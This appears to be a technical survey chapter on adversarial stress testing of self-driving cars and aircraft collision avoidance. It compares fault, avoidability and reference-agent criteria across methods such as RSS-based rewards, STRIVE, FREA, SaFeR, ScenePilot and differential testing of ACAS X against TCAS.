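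The sign of the new term looks wrong. Corso and colleagues assume that runs with more improper driving are more likely to end in a collision, so the term should steer the adversary towards such runs. As printed, it does the opposite. With the original constants, the adversary's penalty for a run that ends without a counted collision is 10,000 if the car behaved properly throughout, and 10,300 if it behaved improperly 30% of the time. The error probably arose because the new term, a fraction the adversary should maximize, replaced a distance it should minimize. Replacing $f_{\text{imp}}$ with $1 - f_{\text{imp}}$ would fix the formula.

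The sign may be only a misprint. Even with the printed sign, a run with a counted collision scores higher than any run without one, so the adversary's highest-scoring runs are still the intended ones. The wrong sign would do the most harm early in training, when counted collisions are rare and the adversary depends on this term for guidance.

The formula also has a loophole. If the adversary hits a car that has behaved properly and the simulator ends the run at the collision, before time $T$, only the third line applies. The adversary then avoids the penalty of 10,000 and scores about as well as it would for a counted collision. To close the loophole, the tester must either continue the run until $T$ or apply the penalty at the moment of collision.

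Corso and colleagues tried the fault rule with one car and one pedestrian at a crosswalk. They trained one adversary on the original reward and another on the new one, sampled 1,000 action sequences from each, and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the new reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than 25% of the time steps in most of them.

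This is good evidence that the reward redirected the search, but weaker evidence that the new collisions were more useful to engineers, because the experiment measured success by the same fraction that the reward selects for. The standard was also lenient, since Corso and colleagues list neither right of way nor the duty to evade among the rules. In their example of a collision found with the original reward, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. The car slows down, but it counts as behaving properly simply because it isn't moving sideways.

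### Variety without a fault term

The second experiment in the same paper used a different reward and no fault rule. Two cars approached the crosswalk at 11.1 and 12.5 m/s, with a pedestrian on each side. The adversary earned more for a failure if it differed from those already found. To compare two paths, Corso and colleagues divided each into $n$ segments, took the centre $c^i$ of each segment, and averaged the distances between corresponding centres:

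$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert .$$

For each failure, the adversary received a reward of $\gamma$ times that failure's average dissimilarity from the best failures found so far, where $\gamma$ sets the weight on variety. Tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Dissimilarity reward |
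|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Between the two cars | 0 | 6 |

In the four failures that the car caused, the lead car braked too little for someone on the crosswalk. In the six between cars, the second car followed the first too closely. The improvement in this table came from variety alone, so it isn't evidence that RSS succeeded. Corso and colleagues left for future work a reward that combines both terms.

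Rewarding variety probably helped because the original reward lets the adversary repeat one easy failure. When repeats earn less reward, the adversary has to look for other failures, and here it found some that were the cars' own mistakes. This may not happen in other tests. A search that rewards variety might instead collect collisions in which a pedestrian walks into a stopped car from many different directions.

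### Combining fault and variety

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used both terms. In a driving simulator, they trained 100 adversaries one after another to attack two driving systems, at a left turn across oncoming traffic and at a pedestrian crossing. When an adversary causes a collision, it receives

$$R = \frac{\varepsilon'}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D_{\omega}(S, S_i) + \varepsilon\, P_{\text{RSS}} .$$

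The first term measures how much the new scenario $S$ differs from up to $K$ stored ones. The second rewards the share of *RSS-critical* frames, which the text defines as frames in which the tested car responds improperly. This share also increases the reward of a run that ends without a collision, so its sign is the opposite of the one Corso and colleagues printed.

Here too, the printed formula doesn't match the text. It counts every frame in which either the lengthwise or the sideways distance is unsafe, whereas under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both are. It also counts these frames regardless of how the tested car responds, so an adversary could increase their share just by driving close to the car.

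The average share of critical frames rose from 1.79% with the baseline to 3.55% with the full method. Cai and colleagues also report an increase of up to 16.33% in accidents for which they blamed the tested car. With the baselines, the car was already to blame for about 50% of accidents in the left turn and nearly 90% in the crossing. The crossing figure is surprising because pedestrians caused almost all the accidents in Corso and colleagues' results. Cai and colleagues explain that slow pedestrians can hardly threaten a fast car. They also penalized their adversary for breaking traffic rules, which may have contributed to the difference.

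In an experiment that tested the terms separately, the fault term substantially increased the number of collisions blamed on the tested car, and adding the variety term reduced it slightly. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which variety increased the number from zero. Variety helps when the search is stuck on collisions that aren't the tested car's fault, but it slightly lowers the number when the fault term is already guiding the search toward collisions that are.

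Engineers can also use a fault verdict to find when the system went wrong. Interfuser, one of the tested systems, drives from camera images and laser scans using a neural network. In one left turn, it properly accelerated at full throttle while the oncoming car was still far away, but improperly stayed at full throttle after that car had begun to swerve out of its way. By the time it braked fully, it was travelling at 8.72 m/s and could no longer avoid the collision. An engineer would therefore look at the decision to keep accelerating rather than at the braking.

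### Rules that bind the adversary

Testers can require the adversary to follow rules instead of judging the tested system. Qin and colleagues do this with ranked rules, and Cai and colleagues do it with a penalty for traffic violations. But even if the adversary drove legally, a collision is not necessarily the tested car's fault.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses "attribution" to mean identifying which vehicle hit the tested car, without asking whether the tested car drove properly. The method uses a language model to choose one *primary adversary* and up to two support vehicles. A program rejects any plan in which a vehicle leaves the road, ignores a signal or moves in a physically unrealistic way. It also rejects plans in which a support vehicle hits the tested car, so if a crash occurs, the primary adversary must be the vehicle that hit it.

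In one test, the tested car replays a recorded drive, so it can't react to the attack. The adversaries succeed in 92.4% of scenarios while staying within the rules and physical limits. The support vehicles are also explicitly meant to reduce the tested car's room to escape. All of them could drive legally and still leave it no way to avoid a collision.

Rules for the adversary settle fault if they are strict enough. If the adversary always responds properly under RSS and nothing blocks the view, any collision between it and the tested car must involve an improper response by the tested car. Ordinary traffic rules don't guarantee this, because two drivers can stay in their lanes, obey every signal and still collide. However, tests with an adversary that always follows RSS can't show how the tested car copes with someone who cuts in recklessly, although RSS requires the car to avoid that collision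 if it can.

### When the adversary controls the sensors

In Corso and colleagues' clearest example of a faulty car, a pedestrian walks out in front of the car, which doesn't stop. The car behaves improperly for the last quarter of the run, and the paper calls it "clearly to blame". That judgment is open to doubt because the paper also says that the failure was caused by sensor noise, which the adversary controlled.

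The car may therefore have responded properly to the pedestrian's perceived position, which differed from the true one. If the tester judges the car by the true position, the adversary can make the car seem at fault by feeding it false information.

When an adversary introduces errors into a car's sensor readings and the car then breaks a driving rule, whether the car is at fault depends on which part of it the tester is judging. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish sensing mistakes from planning mistakes, and they define Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on the assumption that the hardware and software work without errors. It is unfair to blame the planning software, which can only respond to the readings it gets. The car as a whole may still be at fault, since a car that needs perfect sensors to drive safely is not safe, but this claim holds only if real sensors could plausibly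 make errors as large and as persistent as the adversary's.

A tester could tell whether a failure came from the planner or from the readings the car received by working out the proper response twice, once from the true positions and once from those readings. If the car's behaviour was improper by both standards, the planner is at fault. If it was improper only by the true positions, the failure came from the readings.

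Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their adversary control only the other road user. One of the systems they test, BehaviorAgent, receives exact information about surrounding traffic, so its failures must come from planning or control. Interfuser uses its own simulated cameras and laser scanner, so any perception errors are its own.

### Shared faults and harmless ones

RSS guarantees only that at least one party responded improperly, so both may have done so. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a collision in which one car turned onto a road in front of another, which kept accelerating. Both cars violated the safety condition, but the paper considers the accelerating car ultimately culpable because its violation was larger just before the crash. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) assigns each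 vehicle a degree of responsibility. In one three-vehicle example, two vehicles share the responsibility because they needed to cooperate to avoid the collision, and the third has none.

A tester usually doesn't need such divisions of fault, though they may matter to an insurer. If a car failed to brake when it should have, it has a defect, however badly the other driver behaved. The tester needs a separate verdict on the tested car, which RSS provides.

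It is harder to decide how much improper driving puts a car at fault. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) defines responsibility formally in the style of RSS. A car is responsible if it departed from the policy at any time between the *blame time*, when the situation became dangerous, and the accident. The paper notes that delays can give the two cars different blame times.

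Corso and colleagues instead use the fraction of the whole run spent driving improperly, which depends on when the run begins. Half a second of improper driving is 5% of a ten-second run but 25% of a two-second run, so with a threshold of 10%, the mistake would count only in the two-second run. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the tested car responded properly in three of the last four frames before the collision, but Cai and colleagues still blame it because the other car had the right of way.

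A fault may also have nothing to do with the collision. Suppose the rules require a car to brake at 7 m/s², and it brakes at 6 m/s² while a pedestrian runs into its side. The car is at fault, but braking harder might not have prevented the collision. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can hold a car responsible for departing from the proper response even when doing so helped other road users. Counting improper time steps can't resolve such cases, because the count doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed the rules.

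### The numbers behind the verdict

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters of RSS, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other. One parameter, $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, is the hardest braking a driver must allow for from the car in front. If it were infinite, every driver would have to treat the car in front as if it were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. If it is too low, drivers can obey the rules and still run into a car that brakes harder than the rules assume.

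The verdict can change depending on which reasonable parameter values are used. In the example with two cars at 20 m/s, the safe distance was 40 m. If the rear car must be able to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the safe distance falls to 13 m. A car following at 30 m is therefore too close with the 4 m/s² setting but well within the rules with the 8 m/s² setting.

Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car has no built-in delay. This makes the standard more lenient by shortening the safe distance, but also stricter because the car must respond immediately once the distance becomes unsafe. In their second experiment, two cars start 17 m apart. With the acceleration and braking limits from the first experiment, the safe distance between them is 2.4 m for a response time of zero and 17.3 m for a response time of one second. With the longer time, the second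 car would be too close before the adversary had done anything. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose these values carefully.

Even the original paper contains a distance that doesn't match its own stated values, and the difference could reverse a verdict. The paper states that a car should not enter the path of a pedestrian running at 10 km/h less than about 15 m ahead of them. With the paper's values (a delay of 0.5 s, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s²), the pedestrian needs only about 5 m to stop. If a car enters the path 10 m ahead and the pedestrian runs into it, the car is responsible under the printed distance but the pedestrian is under the calculated one.

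The share of collisions attributed to the tested car depends on the choice of careful-driver model as well as its parameters. Xiao and colleagues attributed 97.1% of the collisions from their generator to the tested car when they used RSS, but 88.7% and 79.7% when they used two other models.

A supporter of RSS can reply that any standard of care involves a choice, and that RSS at least makes that choice explicit. A court that decides whether a driver was "too close" also chooses a distance, but nobody can rerun its judgement with a different number. This is a good reason for testers to publish their parameters and report how varying them changes the verdicts.

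### Blameless and often hit

A car can follow every rule and still be a hazard. Suppose its software sometimes mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard on an open highway. The following-distance rule allows the front car to brake at up to $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ at any time, with or without a reason. If the driver behind was too close and hits it, that driver is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that highway drivers often stay much less than 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, so such collisions could be common.

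An adversary using Corso and colleagues' fault reward would earn nothing for finding these collisions, and a fault filter would discard them all. The test would therefore miss a defect that the car's passengers would notice within a week.

Looking for faults without waiting for a collision doesn't solve this. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) uses RSS to define a *decision failure rate*, the share of test runs in which the car fails to yield or reduce the risk in a right-of-way conflict. This measure can catch a car that drove badly but avoided a crash by luck. It can't catch a car that brakes for shadows, because doing so doesn't violate anyone's right of way. To find that defect, a tester would have to keep the collisions in which the car was not at fault and check whether it gets hit more often than others in the same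 traffic.

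## Avoidability: could any action have prevented the failure?

If a car brakes hard for a shadow and is hit from behind, it is not responsible under the fault criterion, because the driver behind should have left more room. Under the avoidability criterion, the car is responsible if any action available to it would have prevented the collision. It meets this criterion because it could have kept driving.

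To make this precise, we need the adversary's recorded moves and a time $t_0$ from which the system may act differently. The failure is avoidable from $t_0$ if there are actions

$$a_{t_0},\dots,a_T \quad\text{such that}\quad s_t \notin E \ \text{ for all } t \ge t_0,$$

while the adversary repeats its recorded moves.

Avoidability and fault don't always coincide in the pedestrian runs, where the car travels at 12 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s² and can't swerve. The collisions in (b) and (d) were avoidable, but the car is not at fault for either under a rule that allows half a second to respond. In (c), the car couldn't avoid the collision once the pedestrian had stepped out 5 m ahead, though it may still be at fault for its speed.

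Testers like the criterion mainly because engineers have nothing to fix when no driving could have prevented a collision. It also seems to require only physics and no traffic law, though this is not entirely true.

### Looking for an escape after the crash

The most direct approach is to cause a crash and then search for an action that would have avoided it. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method named STRIVE, which starts from eight-second recordings of real traffic, keeps the first two seconds and changes the other six. A neural network trained on recorded traffic turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a path, and STRIVE adjusts those numbers until a vehicle hits the tested car.

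STRIVE then runs a second optimisation to find a path on which the tested car avoids every collision. It keeps the other vehicles on the paths that caused the crash and adjusts the numbers that determine the tested car's path, with a penalty for driving to which the network assigns a low probability. If it finds no such path, STRIVE discards the scenario.

Rempe and colleagues tested two planners, the software that chooses the car's path. One replayed the recorded drive, and STRIVE made it crash in 43.7% of the selected scenes. The other followed hand-written rules and reacted to traffic. It crashed in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before STRIVE changed them. The second optimisation found a way to avoid 82.4% of the replay planner's crashes and 86.8% of the rule-based planner's. It was least likely to find one for crashes from behind, which Rempe and colleagues explain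 are often caused by the following driver.

The paper's baseline was a search that adjusts one vehicle's acceleration directly, without the traffic model. Where both methods caused a crash, the solver found a way to avoid it in 83.5% of STRIVE's scenarios and 73.4% of the baseline's.

An escape found by the solver is good evidence that the crash was avoidable, at least in simulation, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it was unavoidable. The solver starts from the path that crashed and improves it gradually, so it can get stuck when braking a little harder makes the result worse and only a sharp swerve would prevent the crash. The solver also penalizes unusual driving, including sharp swerves. Some of the 13% to 18% of crashes that STRIVE discarded were therefore probably avoidable. The baseline's lower figure may have a similar explanation, because its adversaries drove in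 ways to which the traffic model assigned very low probability, and the solver may have worked poorly against them.

The rule-based planner also shows that whether a crash was avoidable depends on which actions count as "open to the system". This planner cannot change lanes. When Rempe and colleagues tried many settings of its parameters, most head-on and rear crashes happened under every setting, so tuning could not prevent them. If only the actions the software can choose count, these crashes were unavoidable and the planner passes. The solver could leave the lane, so the escapes it found pointed to the planner's inability to do so. For a tester, the sensible standard is usually what the vehicle can do, since the software is what is being tested.

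### Keeping an escape open during the search

STRIVE takes minutes on each crash before finding out whether the tested car could have avoided it. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the adversary to leave the tested car a way to avoid a collision at every moment. This requires knowing, in any situation, whether such a way still exists.

They use a *reachability value function*. Let $h(s)$ measure the danger in state $s$. It is $-1$ if every other vehicle is more than 0.1 m away and 18 if one is closer. The value of a state is

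$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\; h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all the ways the tested car could drive. In plain terms, we pick a way of driving, follow it, and note the worst moment. We then choose the way of driving whose worst moment is the least bad. If the result is $-1$, at least one way of driving never comes within 10 cm of anything. If it is 18, every way of driving ends in contact. The *largest feasible region* is the set of states with $V^*(s) \le 0$, those from which the car can still escape.

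In the pedestrian example, we can work out the region by hand. The car can avoid a collision only by braking, so a state with speed $v$ and distance $d$ is feasible when $d$ is more than about $v^2/12$. The boundary is at 12 m when the speed is 12 m/s, and at about 2 m when it is 5 m/s.

Real traffic is too complicated for this, so Chen and colleagues train a network on 300,000 recorded interactions. The value of an action is roughly the larger of the current danger and the value of the next state. The network sets each state's value close to the lowest value among the actions in the data, as a substitute for the minimum over all ways of driving.

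If all the training data came from one driving policy, the network would learn where that policy can avoid a collision, which Chen and colleagues point out is only a subset of the true region. If that policy were STRIVE's rule-based planner, any approach that calls for a lane change would look hopeless. An adversary trained to avoid hopeless situations would stay away from those approaches, so testing would never reveal the planner's worst defect. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues combine data from two driving programs and add encounters with a hostile adversary. The learned region still changed with the training settings, which they attribute to too little data.

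During training, the adversary's objective depends on whether the tested car is inside the region now and at the next step:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{reward}} & \text{if both states are feasible},\\ -A_{\text{danger}} & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the *advantage* of an action, or how much better it is than the adversary's usual choice. While the car has a way out, the adversary tries to reach a point on the car's planned route, which earns it a reward. Once the way out disappears, or is about to, the adversary learns to restore it. The second term has a plus sign in the paper, but I use a minus sign here because the paper's text says that the adversary should reduce the danger.

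The comparison used the same competent driving program throughout, in two simulated towns. For runs that ended in a collision, the last two columns give the distance between the two vehicles when the collision became unavoidable. A shorter distance means the adversary left the car able to avoid the collision for longer.

| Adversary | Collisions, town 1 | Collisions, town 2 | Distance, town 1 | Distance, town 2 |
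|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, an earlier generator | 76.7% | not tested | 7.5 m | not tested |
| Same reward, no feasibility term | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 m | 12.4 m |
| Fixed penalty for infeasible states | 11.3% | 24.3% | 9.1 m | 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 m | 4.9 m |

The switch between objectives worked better than a penalty, perhaps because an adversary can still gain overall from reaching its goal if the reward is larger than the penalty. The distances are a slightly circular measure, since they come from the same learned region that FREA's adversary trained on. A low number of collisions doesn't by itself show that a test is good, because an adversary that did nothing would cause none. But the paper also reports that near misses were more frequent than in ordinary traffic, so FREA's adversary was having some effect.

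A more practical check is whether cars learn from such encounters. In town 1, a car trained against FREA crashed in 3% of runs in ordinary traffic. The crash rate was 11% for a car trained in ordinary traffic and 17% for one trained against the adversary without the feasibility term. That fits the worry that an agent learns little from collisions it can't avoid. In town 2, however, the three cars crashed in 40%, 39% and 40% of runs.

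*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the feasible region with a limit on plausibility. A network trained on recorded traffic ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning by how likely a human driver would be to choose them. The adversary considers only the 20 most likely. Among those that leave the tested car a way to avoid failure, it picks the one that brings it closest to that car. If none of the 20 does, it picks the one with the lowest danger value.

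The evaluation had two stages. The tested car first replayed its recorded drive, which gave a collision rate. A planner that reacts to traffic, DiffusionPlanner, then took over, and the paper counted how often it solved the scenario. These are the results on recordings from Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars:

| Method | Collision rate, replayed car | Solution rate, reacting planner |
|---|---|---|
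| ADV-BMT, an earlier generator | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative, because they differ only in the feasible region. Adding it lowered the collision rate by about seven points and raised the solution rate by 34 points. ADV-BMT's low solution rate shows that one planner failed to avoid most of its collisions, but a better planner might have succeeded, so the rate doesn't establish Cui and colleagues' conclusion that most of them were theoretically unavoidable. DiffusionPlanner also drove in a third of the data used to learn SaFeR's region, so the region may suit that planner particularly well.

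SaFeR and FREA can also count unsafe maneuvers as escapes. SaFeR's danger function includes only the distance to the adversary, so a maneuver that avoids the adversary but hits a third vehicle could count. FREA's function includes all the other vehicles but not the edge of the road, so driving off the road could count.

### Solvable, but too hard for the deployed system

A scenario can be too easy to be informative even if the car is able to avoid failure. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore targets the *boundary band*, the scenarios that are physically solvable but that the deployed system fails. The paper objects that FREA's region depends on the controller. This objection applies to the learned version, whose data came from two particular programs, but not to the region as defined, because the minimum covers every way of driving.

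ScenePilot uses a neural network to estimate the risk $\phi$ that the deployed system will crash, and a separate formula to score whether physics still allows an escape ($\sigma$). The adversary maximizes the total risk while keeping the total of $\sigma$ above a threshold $\varepsilon$. As in FREA, it switches to restoring feasibility whenever $\sigma$ is too low at the current or next moment. Constraining only the average over the whole run would let the adversary offset a few moments when escape is impossible with many when it is easy.

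The score starts from the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but removes the response time and lets both vehicles brake as hard as they can. Let $u_x$ and $u_y$ be the fractions of the required clearance that are missing lengthwise and sideways, after some credit for what a swerve could add. Then

$$\sigma = 1 - \sqrt{u_x^2 + u_y^2},$$

and a moment counts as physically solvable if $\sigma \ge 0$.

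This is an estimate, not a proof that an escape exists. If half the required clearance is missing in both directions, $\sigma$ is about 0.29, so the moment counts as solvable even though full braking would not keep the vehicles apart in either direction. On the other hand, Ruan and colleagues assume that the tested car can brake at no more than 3 m/s², half the figure in the pedestrian example, so a car at 15 m/s would need 37.5 m to stop for a stationary obstacle.

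In some of the scenarios, the adversary caused collisions less often when the threshold $\varepsilon$ left the car more room. It caused them in 37.6% of training runs when $\varepsilon$ was between 0 and 0.1, in 10.7% when it was between 0.2 and 0.3, and in none at 0.35.

Across eight kinds of traffic scenario, ScenePilot's collision rate was 89.3%. The best of seven baselines, ChatScene, which uses a language model to write scenarios as code, reached 83.1%. But the tested systems were weak. Each received only four numbers, including its own speed and whether there was a vehicle in front, so it could not detect a car coming from the side. In a separate test with 100 left-turn cases, more capable systems crashed far less often. With ScenePilot's scenarios, CARLA Autopilot, the simulator's built-in driver, crashed in 11% of cases, and TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, crashed in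 16%. With KING's scenarios, they crashed in 9% and 4%.

Ruan and colleagues then retrained one of the weak systems on the generated scenarios. Its collision rate on routes it had not trained on fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, or to 13.4% when it trained on ChatScene's scenarios instead. This is some of the best evidence that solvable failures exist, because a scenario must be survivable if a car can learn to survive it.

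### A rule for the last two seconds

All of these methods need a trained network or a fairly elaborate formula. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, label collisions with simple arithmetic. Their generator uses one language model to write highway scenarios with two hostile vehicles, and a stronger one to give it advice when progress stalls. A collision is avoidable if, at any sampled instant in the two seconds before impact, the tested car had at least 5 m of room to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

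$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5 \text{ m},$$

where $v$ is its speed in m/s and 6.5 m/s² is its assumed braking. At 15 m/s the required distance is 18.8 m.

The experiments compared the generator with ChatScene and with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that evolves the positions of the hostile vehicles. These are the shares of collisions labelled avoidable when the tested car's target speed was 60 mph and 48 mph:

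| Generator | 60 mph | 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 24% | 79% |
| PAFOT | 31% | 31% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 40% | 80% |

Teach-to-Crash came first at both speeds, but its lead over ChatScene almost disappeared at the lower one. The rule may explain part of the suspiciously large jump between the columns. Suppose a car drives into a stationary vehicle at 60 mph (26.8 m/s) without braking, and there is no room to swerve. Two seconds before impact it is 53.6 m away, but the rule requires 56.8 m, so the collision counts as unavoidable even if the vehicle had been in plain view for a kilometre. At 48 mph the car is 42.9 m away and needs only 36.9 m, so the same mistake counts as avoidable. For a car that doesn't brake, the verdict changes at about 56 mph, which lies between the two speeds in the experiment. This can't be the whole explanation, because PAFOT's share didn't change.

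The rule can also make the opposite error and label an unavoidable collision avoidable. In case (c), the car hits the pedestrian about 0.4 s after they step out, so the road ahead was still clear for most of the two-second window. The collision was therefore avoidable under the rule as worded. So was the collision in case (d), if the pedestrian walks into the front of a car that has been standing for two seconds. A stationary car needs only 1.5 m of clear road, and a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s was 2.8 m away when the window began. The rule would label all four pedestrian collisions avoidable.

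Ghazal and colleagues describe the rule's parameters as heuristic choices, say that the rule is no substitute for reachability analysis, and treat the label "avoidable" as only weak evidence of a flaw that engineers could correct.

### Escapes that no driver could find

The rule went wrong in case (c) because it allowed braking at a moment when nobody had any reason to brake. STRIVE's solver has a stronger form of this advantage, since it is given the path of every vehicle for the next six seconds. Suppose such a solver can act from 0.6 s before the pedestrian in case (c) steps out. Its solution will be to brake as hard as possible while the pedestrian is still standing on the pavement, so that the car stops just in time when the pedestrian steps out as recorded. Only someone who had already watched the recording would choose to brake then.

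Requiring a *policy*, a rule that uses only what the car has seen so far, instead of a list of actions changes nothing for a single run, because "brake at 3.2 seconds" is also a policy. Missing information matters only when we compare runs that look alike to the car. Suppose a thousand pedestrians stand at the kerb and one steps out. A car that can't tell them apart must brake for all of them or for none. It could brake for all of them and prevent the collision, but that would make it useless and perhaps dangerous to whoever is behind it. Physical facts alone can't settle whether a car should drive like that, so we also need a standard of proper conduct.

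FREA's learned region is less exposed to this objection, because its network evaluates a situation without information about how that particular run will end. But if the network can't distinguish which of several similar situations lead to contact, its output tends towards an average of the outcomes. With 18 for contact and $-1$ for safety, the average rises above zero when more than one outcome in 19 is contact. The region then contains the states where the probability of contact is below about 5%, a limit that follows from the choice of 18. A value of 12, which Chen and colleagues also tried together with a larger safety distance, would raise the limit to about 8%.

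The best evidence that a crash could have been avoided without hindsight is another driver that avoids it while reacting in real time. In the test with 100 left-turn cases, BehaviorAgent, a rule-based program, crashed in 77, while CARLA Autopilot crashed in 11. Autopilot, without knowing the future, therefore avoided crashing in at least 66 of the cases where BehaviorAgent crashed.

### When the clock starts

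Whether a collision counts as avoidable can depend on the starting time $t_0$ used in the definition. If a collision is avoidable from some moment, it is also avoidable from every earlier one, since the car can repeat what it did until that moment and then avoid the collision. Moving $t_0$ earlier can therefore make an unavoidable collision avoidable, but never the reverse.

Every collision is unavoidable in the instant before contact, so Ruan and colleagues leave out the last 0.8 s when they count physically hopeless moments. But almost every collision is avoidable if the car could have stayed parked. When Ruan and colleagues retrained their car, they accepted only versions that completed more than 30% of the route, to rule out those that had learned to avoid collisions by stopping.

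A tester can avoid an arbitrary choice of $t_0$ by reporting the last moment at which an escape still existed. For the pedestrian runs, this is the last moment at which full braking would have prevented contact:

| Run | Last chance to brake |
|---|---|
| (a) steps out at 30 m | 1.5 s after the pedestrian steps out |
| (b) steps out at 14 m | 0.17 s after |
| (c) steps out at 5 m | 0.58 s before |
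| (d) walks into the stopped car | before the car came to rest |

In (a) and (b), these times are also the longest reaction times that would have prevented the failure. An attentive person can react within 1.5 s but not within 0.17 s. In (c), the car needed to slow down before anyone was in the road, which is reasonable to expect beside a school but not on a motorway.

The starting time matters even more when avoidability constrains the adversary during the search. Chen and colleagues show that the infeasible region grows as the tested car speeds up, so an adversary that must always leave the car able to avoid a collision has to give a faster car more room. In the pedestrian example, the adversary could step out 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s, but it would have to leave about 33 m for a car travelling at 20 m/s. A car that approached every crossing much too fast would meet only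 pedestrians who gave it room to stop, and the test would never show that it had been speeding.

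## Reference agents: would a competent stand-in have failed too?

CARLA Autopilot avoided most of BehaviorAgent's crashes, and a tester can turn this kind of comparison into a criterion. In the *substitution test*, the tester reruns the situation with the adversary's behaviour unchanged and a reference agent in place of the system under test. The failure counts against the system under test only if the reference agent succeeds.

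Xiao and colleagues write this as a formula. Let $x$ be the adversary's recorded behaviour, and let $C(\text{driver}, x)$ be 1 if that driver has a collision when the adversary does $x$, and 0 otherwise. A collision is attributable when

$$C(\text{system under test}, x) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad C(\text{reference}, x) = 0.$$

A collision can be avoidable without being attributable to the car, as in run (b) of the pedestrian example, where the pedestrian steps out 14 m ahead. Instant braking would have prevented the collision, but a reference driver with a reaction time of 0.5 s hits the pedestrian too. In run (a), the same driver stops in time, so the collision is attributable to the car, which never braked.

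Every failure this test attributes to the system is avoidable, because the reference avoided it. Unlike STRIVE's solver, the reference has to find a way to do so without hindsight. The test can also attribute a rear-end collision to a car that brakes for shadows, since a careful driver would have kept going and not been hit.

The hard part is choosing the reference agent. Testers have mostly used an older system that does the same job or a model of a good human driver.

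### A new aircraft system against the old one

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large aircraft already carried, was an obvious reference for ACAS X. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues looked for near collisions that happen with ACAS X but not with TCAS.

One way to do this is to search for failures of ACAS X as usual, replay each one with TCAS, and keep those that TCAS resolves. Lee and colleagues object that such a search takes no account of the baseline while it is running, so it may spend its time on encounters that neither system can handle. Their alternative runs two simulators at once, identical except that one contains ACAS X and the other TCAS. The adversary picks one random seed per step for both. Over a whole run, its reward is

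$$G = F_1 - F_2 + \sum_t \left(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\right), \qquad F_i = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if simulator } i \text{ has a near collision},\\ -d_i & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

Simulator 1 contains the system under test, $p_{i,t}$ is the likelihood of step $t$ in simulator $i$, and $d_i$ is the distance by which the aircraft miss each other. If both systems fail, $F_1$ and $F_2$ cancel. The adversary then does no better than in an uneventful run where the aircraft miss by the same distance in both simulators.

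The reward keeps rising with $d_2$ even after TCAS has clearly resolved the conflict. If the distance is in feet, as in the paper's plots, ten extra feet of clearance offset a drop in likelihood by a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. The search may therefore rank a very unlikely encounter that TCAS resolves by a wide margin above a much likelier one that it resolves narrowly, although the tester would probably rather see the narrow one.

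Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for encounters between two aircraft, spending three hours on each with one processor, and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near collision, and these came from 10 starting situations. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 near collisions from 22 starting situations. They call this difference reassuring because it agrees with large sampling studies, in which ACAS X lowered the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. I put more weight on the number of starting situations than on the number of runs, since several runs from one start may be variants of the same encounter.

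In one encounter, two aircraft were closing on each other's altitude, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but the pilots took five seconds to respond, and the aircraft had crossed in altitude by then. ACAS X then issued a stronger instruction in the same direction, which brought them back together. TCAS gave no instruction, and the aircraft passed safely. In two other examples, TCAS resolved the conflict because it alerted the pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer to give fewer unnecessary alerts, and these failures are one result of that delay.

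A failure like this is attributable to ACAS X because the baseline did not share it, but it doesn't mean ACAS X is the worse system. The swapped search found more cases where the baseline failed and ACAS X did not. A tester who only substitutes the reference into failed ACAS X runs would miss these.

Comparing the system with a reference agent also does little to make the encounters plausible. Lee and colleagues judged all the near collisions with ACAS X operationally rare, and in one case they doubted whether aircraft could get into the starting position. They also had to add a separate penalty for runs in which a pilot accelerated hard against an instruction, because the developers already knew about such cases.

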